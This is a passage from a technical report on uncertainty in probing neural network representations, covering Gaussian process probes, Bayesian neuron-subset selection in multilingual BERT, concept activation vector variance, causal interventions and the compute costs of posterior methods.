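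4. A positive label should turn Beta(ε, ε) into Beta(ε + s, ε), where s is the strength of a label. The method imitates this with an artificial, noisy observation of each process. For f_A the observed value is ln(ε + s) − u/2, with noise variance u = ln(1 + 1/(ε + s)). For f_B it is μ, with noise variance v. A negative label swaps the two.
5. The posterior then has an exact formula. Let K hold the kernel values between the N labelled inputs, **k** those between a new input r and the labelled ones, **y** the artificial observations of f_A, and U their noise variances on a diagonal. The posterior mean and variance of f_A(r) are

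μ + **k**ᵀ(K + U)⁻¹(**y** − μ) and v − **k**ᵀ(K + U)⁻¹**k**

The same formulas give f_B. The mean of f(r) is the difference of the two means, and its variance, called the latent variance below, is the sum of the two variances.

For the kernel, Wang and colleagues append a 1 to each representation and take the cosine of the angle between the extended vectors:

k(r, r′) = v (rᵀr′ + 1) / √[(rᵀr + 1)(r′ᵀr′ + 1)]

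(The paper prints the vector lengths without squares, but k(r, r) = v holds only if they are squared.) With this kernel, f_A and f_B are linear functions with independent Gaussian weights, applied to the extended vectors after rescaling them to a common length. GPP is therefore a Bayesian linear probe with a bias term, similar to the conjugate probe from the start of the report and to the cosine prior on functions in the previous section.

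The appended 1 makes the scale of the activations matter again. Two perpendicular vectors of length 10 have a similarity k/v of 0.01, so a label on one hardly affects the probe's prediction for the other. If both have length 0.1, the similarity is 0.99, and the probe treats them as nearly the same input.

### Three outputs

Wang and colleagues compute three quantities from the posterior of g(r). The names of the last two come from a framework for human judgment that Fox and Ulkumen (2011) proposed in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*.

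- Judged probability is the posterior predictive, E[g].
- Alea is the average entropy of the label given g, E[−g ln g − (1 − g) ln(1 − g)]. It is high for fuzzy concepts.
- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g itself, −H[g]. It is meant to be high when the probe has enough evidence to determine g.

In one example, Wang and colleagues use CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, to represent photographs. The query is a picture of a rabbit, and they report how the probe's outputs change as they add labelled images.

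| Labelled images | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.44 |
| A rabbit, positive | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The same, plus a dog, negative | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus a second rabbit, positive | 0.79 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| The same, but with the second rabbit negative | 0.37 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

Without labels, the alea is 0.44, but the exact Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives 0.13. The difference comes from the Gaussian approximation in step 2, which gives a prior with a standard deviation of 0.33 instead of 0.46, so concepts start out fuzzier than the stated prior implies. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting ε when it matters that the approximation matches the stated prior.

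### Colour in a network trained on shapes

The main experiments use 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. The images vary in floor, wall and object colour (ten of each), size, shape and orientation. Wang and colleagues grouped the colours into warm and cool and the sizes into small and large, then trained three convolutional networks on different labels:

- The first had to name the shape, the size and all three colour groups, which makes 64 classes.
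- The second had to name only the shape and size (8 classes).
- The third had to name only the three colour groups (8 classes).

They probed each network for the colour, shape and size concepts, and compared GPP with an ordinary linear probe and a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier. They scored the probes by AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the images.

GPP and the linear probe performed about equally well and needed equally few labels, as few as ten for colour. Ranking images correctly therefore didn't require a posterior. The second network had a high AUROC for colour, although it wasn't trained to report colour. Wang and colleagues explain that only colour separates the object from its background, so the network must use it to find the shape. The third network, trained on colour, had low scores for shape and size.

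All the probes produced the colour result, so it isn't evidence for the Bayesian method in particular. It also lacks a comparison with an untrained network, which might preserve colour just as well, since colour is visible in the pixels.

### Flipped labels

GPP showed its advantage when Wang and colleagues made the concepts fuzzy. Using the first network and the colour concepts, they randomly changed some positive training labels to negative, so that each positive image kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A good probe should give new positive images a judged probability close to that value.

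The baseline was a bootstrap ensemble of 100 logistic-regression probes. Each probe trains on a sample the same size as the labelled image set, drawn from it with replacement, so an image can appear several times or not at all. The spread of the 100 predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Many researchers would consider this an easy substitute for a posterior.

When positive images kept their labels half the time, about half the ensemble's predictions for those images were above 0.8 and the other half below 0.2 once it had eight or more labels. Their average was close to the correct 0.5, but individual predictions didn't show that the concept was fuzzy. The ensemble's episteme was also higher with two labels than with more. GPP's judged probabilities instead gathered around 0.5 as its episteme rose, and its alea approached the correct value of 0.69. Across all numbers of labels, GPP's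 judged probabilities correlated much better with the true ones than the ensemble's did.

This is probably because the activations have more coordinates than there are labelled images. A linear probe can then fit almost any labels, including the flipped ones, and resampling only changes which labels it fits. The probes in the ensemble can make different predictions for an image, but each prediction is still confident. Stronger weight decay might have made those predictions less extreme, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior from that of the posterior.

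In one of these tests, the ensemble would have looked better than GPP if judged by accuracy. When only a quarter of the positive images kept their labels, GPP correctly gave most positive images a probability below 0.5. Its accuracy against the original labels, with a threshold of 0.5, was therefore only about 50%. But its AUROC was almost 1.0, so the representation still separated the classes nearly perfectly, and only the threshold was wrong for such labels.

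The correlation can also miss a systematic error, because it measures whether judged probabilities rise with the true ones, not whether they match. If a researcher collects a great many labels at one input and three-quarters are positive, the formulas above, with ε = 0.1 and s = 5, converge to a judged probability of 0.69 rather than 0.75. This happens because the artificial observations average logarithms instead of adding counts. Adding pseudo-counts directly to a Beta distribution would give 0.75.

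A higher strength setting also narrows the posterior. With 50 positive and 50 negative labels at one input, a Beta posterior has a standard deviation of 0.050 if it counts each label once and 0.022 if it counts each label five times. If the labels are independent, a strength of 5 therefore makes the uncertainty about g less than half what the labels justify.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If epistemic uncertainty is high far from the labelled inputs, it should also identify inputs unlike any in the probe's training data. Wang and colleagues tested this with images of random noise. They scored each image by its latent variance instead of its episteme, because the variance takes less computation and is less sensitive to the prior. The documentation of *GPax*, a code library that implements GPP, contains the same advice.

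On 3D Shapes, the task was to separate 1,024 ordinary images from 1,024 noise images. Ten other tasks used real photographs from ImageNet, such as dogs against snakes and cats against birds. Each used 128 photographs and 128 noise images, and the probe received 2 to 18 labels. The representations came from CoCa and ResNet-50, an image classifier. The competing scores were the linear probe's highest class probability, the distance to the nearest labelled images, the Mahalanobis distance (which takes account of how the activations vary) and the spread of the bootstrap ensemble.

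GPP consistently performed about as well as the best detector for each task, though it wasn't always the best itself. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, possibly because it needs a covariance matrix for all the coordinates, which a handful of labelled images can't determine.

Noise is an easy outlier to detect, though. A probe trained to tell cats from dogs is much more likely to be given a photograph of a bird than a screen of random pixels, and the bird's activations are probably closer to those of the labelled images. The ten tasks already include photographs that would allow this test, but Wang and colleagues used only noise. Their results therefore don't show whether GPP gives a warning when a concept is applied slightly outside its usual range, which is when a warning would be most useful to a researcher.

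### The olive and the blicket

Wang and colleagues also applied GPP to their opening example. For "fruit", the probe gave the olive a judged probability of 57%, an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For "blicket", it gave the olive on a tree a judged probability of 91%, an episteme of 0.49 and an alea of 0.22. They conclude that the judged probabilities match those of people, but they cite human data only for "fruit", where the probe's 57% is close to the human figure of 60%.

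The "blicket" result conflicts with the paper's own rule for rational judgment. Under that rule, the judged probability should be closer to 0.5 when episteme is low, and a probability near 0 or 1 would be irrational. Fox and Ulkumen describe the extreme case, certainty without any knowledge, as "blind faith or superstition". A judged probability of 91% with an episteme of 0.49 is a milder case of the same problem, as is the 96% produced by a single label in the rabbit example.

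The prior explains both results. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, one positive label turns Beta(0.1, 0.1) into Beta(5.1, 0.1), which has a mean of 0.98. The label's effect on other inputs depends on their similarity to the labelled one.

| Similarity to the one positive example | Judged probability | Latent variance | ln(5 / latent variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 4.49 | 0.11 |
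| 0.71 | 0.91 | 3.06 | 0.49 |
| 0.89 | 0.96 | 2.07 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.30 |

At a similarity of 0.3, the judged probability is already 0.70, although 94% of the latent variance remains. So the rule that judged probability stays near 0.5 until there is good evidence doesn't hold for this prior.

The row for a similarity of 0.71 reproduces the published judged probability for "blicket", and its alea is also 0.22. The last column matches the published episteme for "blicket", for the single rabbit and for the case without labels. The published values therefore appear to be the logarithm of 5 divided by the latent variance, not −H[g]. They can't be −H[g], because any distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.91 has a negative entropy of at least 1.41 nats. If episteme were computed as −H[g], it would be about 1.58 for "blicket" and 0.45 for "fruit", which reverses their published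 order.

Episteme, as defined, is a poor measure of evidence when the prior favours sharp concepts, because a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1 has low entropy even without any labels. The exact Beta(0.1, 0.1) has an episteme of 6.3 nats, and two conflicting labels reduce it to 0.49, even though they add evidence. Fox and Ulkumen's framework avoids this problem because they measure knowledge by asking people how much they feel they know.

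The quantity behind BALD, the active-learning rule mentioned earlier, would be a better choice. It is the entropy of the judged probability minus the alea, and it measures how much knowing g would help predict the next label. In the exact Beta example it falls from 0.56 nats without labels to 0.05 after two conflicting ones, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. For the olives it is about 0.08 for "blicket" and 0.05 for "fruit", against 0.25 for GPP without labels. By this measure, a single example removed two-thirds of the epistemic uncertainty about blickets, and the 91% is consistent with the prior.

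The prior may not suit a newly invented word. With a uniform prior and a strength of 1, one positive label gives Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 67%, even for an identical input. That is nearer to the 60% that Wang and colleagues imagine a person might say. People also don't always stay close to 50% when their uncertainty is epistemic. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that they give more extreme probabilities for events they regard as knowable than for events they regard as random.

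### Beyond images and yes-or-no concepts

All the published experiments with GPP test binary concepts in image models, and all use the same ε and s. Wang and colleagues say that handling more than two classes would only require replacing the Beta prior with its multi-class version, the Dirichlet. They recommend choosing ε and s by eye, from plots of the distributions that different values produce. Both settings affect whether a concept looks fuzzy, so a study of real concepts would need to vary them, as with the prior widths in the previous section.

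Nothing in the method is specific to images, but no extension to language models seems to have been published from 2024 to 2026. The closest papers also use Gaussian processes on frozen embeddings, but for other purposes. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) fits them to language-model embeddings to choose laboratory experiments. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them to replace the embedding of each image or text with a distribution that is wider for ambiguous inputs, so the uncertainty is about the representation, not the probe.

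Other studies use ordinary probes to study a language model's uncertainty rather than the researcher's. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trains probes on a small model's activations to identify tokens where that model's uncertainty is mainly epistemic, using labels derived from a larger model.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to measuring fuzziness. It fits a linear regression at each layer to predict how much people disagreed about a multiple-choice question. This requires many people's answers to each question, whereas GPP can infer fuzziness from single labels on similar inputs. The regression also gives only a point estimate, so a prediction of moderate disagreement could mean that people are divided or that the training data contained no similar questions.

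Such a warning would be useful for language-model probes. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), an uncertainty probe on one model's last-layer embedding had an AUROC of 0.71 on biographies like those in its training data. Its average was 0.60 on eight other sets of texts, including biographies from a different source and descriptions of cities and films. A GPP fitted to the same labels might not rank the claims any better, but high latent variance could show which predictions the labels barely support. A researcher would first have to rescale the activations. GPP appends a 1 to each activation vector as a bias term, but the vectors in later layers are often so long that the 1 has almost no effect.

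## Uncertainty about where a property is encoded: neurons and directions

Researchers also want to know which neurons (single coordinates of the representation vector) or which direction in the representation encodes a property. Claims about this concern the probe's weights, which can remain very uncertain even when the labels determine the probe's predictions precisely.

### Two neurons with nearly the same signal

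This example reuses the conjugate linear probe, with noise and prior variances of 1. Of the 100 labelled words, half are nouns (+1) and half are not (−1). The representation has two neurons, each with mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the label. Their correlation is 0.999, so they carry nearly the same signal.

1. The matrix XᵀX has 100 on its diagonal and 99.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues measure how much the words vary along each direction. They are 199.9 for the shared direction, where both neurons rise together, and 0.1 for the opposing direction, where one rises as the other falls.
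2. Adding the prior precision of 1 and inverting gives a posterior variance of 0.005 along the shared direction and 0.91 along the opposing one.
3. The sum w₁ + w₂ therefore has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference w₁ − w₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.35, barely narrower than the 1.41 it had before any labels.
4. Each weight on its own has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.68.

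The posterior is a long, thin ridge along the line w₁ + w₂ = 0.8. The probes (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (1.2, −0.4) all lie on it, and they make almost identical predictions because the two neurons' activations almost never differ. For a new word with activations (1, 1), the prediction is 0.80 with an epistemic standard deviation of only 0.10.

There is therefore strong evidence that the pair encodes part of speech, since the sum of the weights is eight standard deviations from zero. The evidence is much weaker for neuron 1 alone, because there is a 28% chance that its weight is negative. Ordinary training with weight decay returns (0.4, 0.4), but this even split comes from the Gaussian prior, so it doesn't show that the neurons contribute equally. A Laplace prior, which corresponds to penalising the weights' absolute values, is constant along the ridge between (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), so it favours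 no particular split.

More labels help only slowly. With 10,000 words, the standard deviation of the sum falls to 0.01, but that of w₁ is still 0.21.

A researcher could instead compare the evidence for probes that use different subsets of the neurons, giving each subset the same prior probability.

| Neurons in the probe | Log evidence, relative to neither (nats) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
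| Neither | 0 | Under one in ten trillion |
| Neuron 1 only | 29.4 | 35.7% |
| Neuron 2 only | 29.4 | 35.7% |
| Both | 29.2 | 28.7% |

The labels rule out a probe that includes neither neuron, but they raise the probability that the probe includes neuron 1 from 50% to only 64%. Automatic relevance determination doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the evidence is almost the same whether it keeps one neuron or both.

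Probes on real models show a similar instability. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports on 150 linear probes, each trained five times with a different part of the data held out. Across probes, the two most dissimilar of the five weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 on a Llama model and 0.84 on a Qwen model, or about 34 degrees apart. The difference between the two classes' mean activations was far more stable, at 0.99. In the two-neuron example, this difference points along (1, 1) because it measures each neuron's relation to the label separately instead of dividing weight between the neurons.

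When neurons outnumber labelled examples, many directions can fit the training data perfectly, and the regularisation or the training procedure determines which one the probe learns. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts it tested.

### Scoring any subset without retraining

The vectors in BERT's standard version have 768 neurons, which gives about 10²³¹ possible subsets. About 10⁷⁹ of these contain exactly 50 neurons. A greedy search avoids trying them all by adding whichever neuron helps most at each step, but choosing 50 neurons this way would still require training about 37,000 probes.

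Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, needed only one. They model the vectors instead of the labels, assuming that the vectors with label t follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_t and covariance S_t. For a subset C of neurons, Bayes' rule then gives

p(t | r_C) ∝ p(t) · N(r_C; μ_{t,C}, S_{t,C})

where the subscript C keeps only the entries for those neurons. To remove a neuron from a Gaussian, one deletes its entry in the mean and its row and column in the covariance. A single fitted model therefore provides a probe for every subset.

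When there are fewer labelled words than neurons, the sample covariance has no inverse, so the probe needs a prior. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior, which is conjugate for a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, and set its parameters partly from the data. They could have computed the exact posterior but used only its MAP estimate, which they found sufficient.

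"Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection" probed multilingual BERT and fastText for grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. About 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find, compared with about 10 for fastText. Two neurons accounted for about 31% of the label's entropy in fastText, roughly twice as much as in BERT. With 50 neurons, fastText led by 5 percentage points.

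These numbers describe how few neurons are enough, but other neurons may also carry the property. In the two-neuron example, a greedy search would pick whichever neuron scored slightly higher and then skip the other, since it adds almost nothing. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose subsets by performance because they suspected that rankings based on a probe's weights were too sensitive to correlated neurons. Their method avoids interpreting the weights, but its choice between near-duplicate neurons is still arbitrary.

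The Gaussian assumption also causes the probe to miss some informative neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText neurons that together separate singular from plural in Portuguese. The neurons' values don't look Gaussian, and the probe did not select this pair.

### A distribution over subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and made the subset itself an unknown variable. Their probe's prediction is an average over all subsets:

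p(t | r) = Σ_C p(t | r_C) p(C)

The prior p(C) gives every subset of neurons the same probability, but it is not neutral about subset size, because most subsets are large. Nearly all the prior probability falls on subsets of 340 to 430 neurons, so a property that needs only 35 is extremely improbable under this prior.

No computer can add up 10²³¹ terms, so Stańczak and colleagues maximise a lower bound, much as the variational code does for weights. The bound uses q(C), an adjustable distribution over subsets.

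1. Multiply and divide each term by q(C). The log probability of a label becomes log E_q[p(t, C | r) / q(C)].
2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).
3. Adding this up over the N labelled words gives

Σₙ log p(tₙ | rₙ) ≥ Σₙ ( E_q[log p(tₙ, C | rₙ)] + H(q) )

where H(q) is the entropy of q, which rewards it for staying spread out. At each training step, the software draws five subsets from q, sets all other neurons to zero and adjusts the probe's weights to predict the labels. It also adjusts q to favour subsets that predicted well. The result is one set of weights that works reasonably well for any subset.

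Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of q. Poisson sampling includes each neuron independently with its own probability. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the number of neurons and then chooses that many. The difference matters for near-duplicates, because only conditional Poisson sampling can express that at least one of the two is included while leaving open which one. In the two-neuron example, the true probability is 64% for both neurons, but the best independent approximation includes one almost certainly and the other with a probability of 45%. Which neuron gets the higher probability would depend on how the optimisation started.

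They tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property in multilingual BERT. The table gives the average information about the label, as a fraction of the label's entropy, for randomly chosen subsets of neurons. They trained the ordinary linear probe on all the neurons at once.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
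| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067 |

The Gaussian probe often had the highest accuracy, so its huge losses come from confident mistakes. Averaging over the posterior would probably have reduced these losses, because the probe's posterior predictive is a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues left this averaging for future work.

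Sharing one set of weights across all subsets of neurons also makes the probe extract less information. For six of the properties, Stańczak and colleagues retrained a linear probe for every subset, which took hours instead of minutes. With 50 neurons, the retrained probes extracted 0.36 of the entropy, while the conditional Poisson probe, which shares its weights, extracted 0.21.

I don't think the width of the fitted q can be read as posterior uncertainty about where the property is encoded. In the bound, the sum over subsets is inside the sum over words, so the model in effect draws a new subset for each word, and the entropy is counted N times. Stańczak and colleagues also multiplied the entropy by 0.01, because this slightly improved performance. If q could take any form, the best q for given weights would then be proportional to exp(100 × the average log probability per word). A posterior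 over a single subset for the whole dataset would have N in place of 100. The spread of q therefore reflects the uncertainty that would be justified with 100 labels, whether the researcher has 200 or 20,000. The neurons that Stańczak and colleagues report come from a greedy search with the trained probe, which returns one best subset, rather than from q.

### Do languages share neurons?

Researchers have mostly used these methods to test whether multilingual models use the same neurons for the same grammatical property in different languages. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) applied the Poisson probe to 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. For each language and category, they picked the 50 most informative neurons. Two languages shared about 20% of these neurons on average, whereas two random sets of 50 out of 768 would share 6.5% on average.

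The overlap varied greatly between categories. For number (singular or plural), it was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs in multilingual BERT and 74% in XLM-R-large, a bigger model. For mood, the figures were 0% and 5%.

Two languages can use the same neurons and still show a low overlap. If both encode grammatical number in the same pair of near-duplicate neurons, each search keeps one of the pair, and half the time the two searches will keep different ones. The significance test compares the overlap with that of random sets, so it doesn't account for these mismatches.

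The overlap between the top-ranked neurons for different languages also depends on the ranking method. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked neurons by how much their mean activation differs between labels. With this ranking, the top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and French had 70 in common in one layer of multilingual BERT, compared with 13 expected by chance. Rankings from the Gaussian probe were rarely consistent across languages. They also tested the rankings separately from the classifiers that use them. In some cases, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with the neurons that a ranking placed last than a linear classifier was with the neurons its own ranking placed first. High accuracy with a chosen subset of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the method chose the right ones.

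Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, used the Poisson probe to follow the overlap across training checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual language model, at three sizes from 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they found the 50 best neurons for number, gender and part of speech in each language. They also fine-tuned the checkpoint on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages.

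Wang and colleagues had expected the overlap to rise steadily, but it fell almost to zero at 600,000 steps in the smallest model and at 400,000 in the middle one, which later recovered. At the same checkpoints, performance fell to near chance in the other languages and also dropped in English. Across language pairs, the correlation between overlap and transfer ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. They concluded that shared neurons are closely connected with a model's ability to transfer what it learns between languages.

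The BLOOM study describes its greedy search as maximising a posterior, but reports only the best subset from each search, not the distribution over subsets. This makes the collapse in overlap hard to interpret. If a damaged checkpoint holds little usable information about number, the search still returns 50 neurons for each language, and these overlap only by chance. Overlap would also be low if each language had its own informative neurons. A posterior over subsets would be nearly flat in the first case and concentrated on different subsets for each language in the second. Since results for English also worsened, general damage seems more likely.

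The collapsed checkpoints may also account for much of the correlation, because both measures drop at those checkpoints. In the largest model, which had no collapse, average overlap and average transfer were not significantly correlated, though only four checkpoints were usable.

### How much a direction varies

Many researchers look for a direction instead of a set of neurons. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped images, from randomly chosen examples. The vector depends on which random examples are chosen. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) treat the vector as random and work out how much it varies.

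Their theorem keeps the n concept examples fixed and lets the number N of random examples grow. Let β_N be the weight vector from penalised logistic regression and β_∞ its limit. Then

√N (β_N − β_∞) → N(0, Σ)

in distribution, where Σ is now a fixed covariance matrix for the sampling noise. The theorem assumes that this limit exists, that the random examples surround the mean of the concept examples in every direction, that their distribution has light tails, and that the classifier's intercept adjusts to the growing imbalance between the classes. Under a further technical condition, the total variance of the weights falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth.

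The reason is easiest to see for a simpler CAV, the mean of the concept examples minus the mean of the random ones. The concept mean is fixed, so the CAV's variance is that of the random mean, which is the variance of a single random example divided by N, the number of independent random examples.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the result on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models, including ResNet-50, BERT and LLaVA-1.5. They varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for every kind of data and every type of classifier.

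Researchers often compute a TCAV score from these vectors, but in most settings its variance stopped falling as N grew. The score is the share of a class's inputs, say zebra images, for which moving the activation along the concept direction increases the model's score for that class. It counts only whether each effect is positive or negative, so if the limiting direction has no effect on an input's class score, the sign depends entirely on the remaining noise in β_N, however small.

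For a stable direction, they therefore recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. This average resembles a Bayesian prediction because it uses a distribution over directions instead of a single direction.

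The variance in the theorem covers only part of the uncertainty about the concept direction, because the concept examples are a sample too. For the difference of means, the variance they contribute is inversely proportional to the number of concept examples. With 50 concept examples, 300 random ones and equal spread in both groups, the concept examples account for six-sevenths of the total variance. Adding random examples makes the result more repeatable but doesn't reduce the variance from the concept examples.

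*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) gives a criterion for when a whole subspace of directions is stable. The criterion uses the matrix Γ = E[rrᵀ], which measures how large the representations r are along each direction.

1. Take the k directions with the largest eigenvalues of Γ as the subspace. The eigengap is the difference between eigenvalue k and eigenvalue k + 1.
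2. Let Δ be the largest error, over all directions, in estimating Γ from the available examples.
3. The sine of the angle between the true and estimated subspaces is then at most about Δ divided by the eigengap.

Huang calls the probe stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap. Simulations with Gaussian and heavy-tailed data agreed with the bound, but Huang didn't test it on a trained network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a subspace that fails it may still be stable. The threshold is also generous, since the bound allows an angle of 64 degrees when Δ is 0.9 times the eigengap, compared with 6 degrees when it is 0.1 times the eigengap.

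In the two-neuron example, Γ has eigenvalues of 1.999 and 0.001, so the shared direction easily passes the criterion. But Γ doesn't involve the labels, so the criterion can show that a subspace is well determined but not that it contains the property. If the nouns were instead the words for which neuron 1 slightly exceeded neuron 2, the shared direction would be just as stable but would carry no information about part of speech.

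### Whether the network uses it

A posterior over probes depends only on the prior and the pairs (r, t). Suppose three networks compute the same vectors at the probed layer, but the next layer reads only neuron 1 in the first network, only neuron 2 in the second, and neither in the third. All three networks produce the same dataset, so for any given prior they produce the same posterior, no matter how many labels the researcher collects.

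Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point in terms of causal inference. Evidence identifies a quantity only if it rules out the quantity's other possible values. A probe measures an association, which several different causal structures can produce. For example, a layer's activations might predict whether a model refuses a request only because something encoded in an earlier layer affects both. To find out whether the later layer influences refusal, a researcher has to change its activations and observe the output.

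Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, probing papers often say that a layer "encodes" a property, and some readers take this to mean that the model uses the property in its computation.

To test whether multilingual BERT uses the selected neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shifted those neurons' activations from the mean for one label towards the mean for another, such as from present to past tense, and had the model predict the word. An intervention succeeded if only the chosen property changed, as when "makes" became "made". The table gives the success rate for layer 2 at the point where changing more neurons stopped raising it much, with the number of neurons in brackets.

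| Property | Linear probe's ranking | Gaussian probe's ranking | Difference-of-means ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian probe's ranking had been the best for decoding a property from a small set of neurons, but here it was the worst. The difference-of-means ranking, usually the weakest for decoding, was the best or nearly the best. So the neurons most useful for decoding a property are not necessarily the ones the model uses most.

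More recent work on transformers supports this. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained models on sequences of balanced brackets, where the depth of nesting is known exactly. Probes could decode the depth, but removing the subspace the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements into simpler features of the model's activations. Removing the features best aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by their activation levels.

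A failed intervention can also mislead. Antverg and Belinkov set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without affecting the output. The model might ignore those neurons, or other neurons might carry the same signal. If the next layer in the two-neuron example uses the average of both neurons, removing neuron 1 only halves the signal, and the output may not change.

The posterior can show which neurons to change together. Its ridge indicates that the labels can't separate neurons 1 and 2, so a researcher should test the pair as well as each neuron alone. The ridge also matters for steering, which means adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The weights (1.2, −0.4) predict the labels about as well as (0.4, 0.4), but adding them moves the two neurons in opposite directions, into a state that ordinary words almost never produce.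 *RAPTOR* (2026) tunes the weight-decay penalty to make steering vectors more stable. It also mentions methods that represent a concept as a distribution over directions, which would let a researcher check whether the effect of steering depends on which plausible direction they choose.

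## What the posterior costs, what it assumes and what it adds

For a linear probe with one output, computing a full posterior takes about as much computation as 1,000 passes of ordinary training, which is far less than running the language model that produces the activations. The assumptions are a bigger problem. If the examples depend on one another, the labels are wrong or the probe has an unsuitable form, the posterior can be too narrow or centred in the wrong place, even if it is computed exactly.

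### Memory and computing

The table compares eight methods for 100,000 labelled activations with 4,096 coordinates each, a common width for models with about eight billion parameters. Each stored number takes 8 bytes. The last column is for a probe with one output and is measured in epochs, where one epoch is one pass of ordinary training through all the labels.

| Method | Memory, one output | Memory, 16 tags | Extra work, one output |
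|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 33 kB | 0.5 MB | None |
| Variational, independent weights | 66 kB | 1 MB | Slower epochs, and usually more of them |
| Laplace, diagonal | 66 kB | 1 MB | About 1 epoch |
| Laplace, Kronecker | 134 MB | 134 MB | About 1,000 epochs |
| Laplace, full covariance | 134 MB | 34 GB | About 1,000 epochs |
| Exact Gaussian process | 80 GB | 80 GB | About 430,000 epochs |
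| Bootstrap, 100 probes | 3.3 MB | 52 MB | 99 more training runs |
| Online code | 33 kB | 0.5 MB | None, if it replaces the ordinary run |

An epoch takes about four arithmetic operations per coordinate for each label, two for the prediction and two for the gradient. A full covariance requires the matrix XᵀX, and adding one label to it takes about 4,096² operations. Computing the whole matrix therefore takes as many operations as 4,096/4, or roughly 1,000, epochs.

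A Gaussian process on the same data uses a kernel matrix with a row and a column for every label. This matrix has 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 80 GB, and GPP has to invert two matrices of this size. Because GPP's kernel describes linear functions, a standard matrix identity gives the same posterior from matrices with a row and a column for every coordinate. These take up 134 MB each and require about 1/200 of the work. Wang and colleagues derive the posterior over the linear weights, but their formula still contains the inverse of the kernel matrix. With few labels, the kernel form takes less memory and computation. For 18 labelled photographs, the kernel matrix has only 324 entries.

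For a single output, the Kronecker factorisation saves no memory, because one of its two matrices has a row and a column for every coordinate, as the full covariance does. It does save memory with 16 tags, where the probe has 65,536 weights and their full covariance would take 34 GB.

The online code requires ten training runs, but together they take about as much compute as one run on the whole dataset if every run has the same number of epochs. Voita and Titov train on subsets that grow from 0.1% to 50% of the data, and the ten percentages add up to 100.05%. Separating the bits for the labels from the bits for the probe requires a final probe trained on all the data, which doubles the compute.

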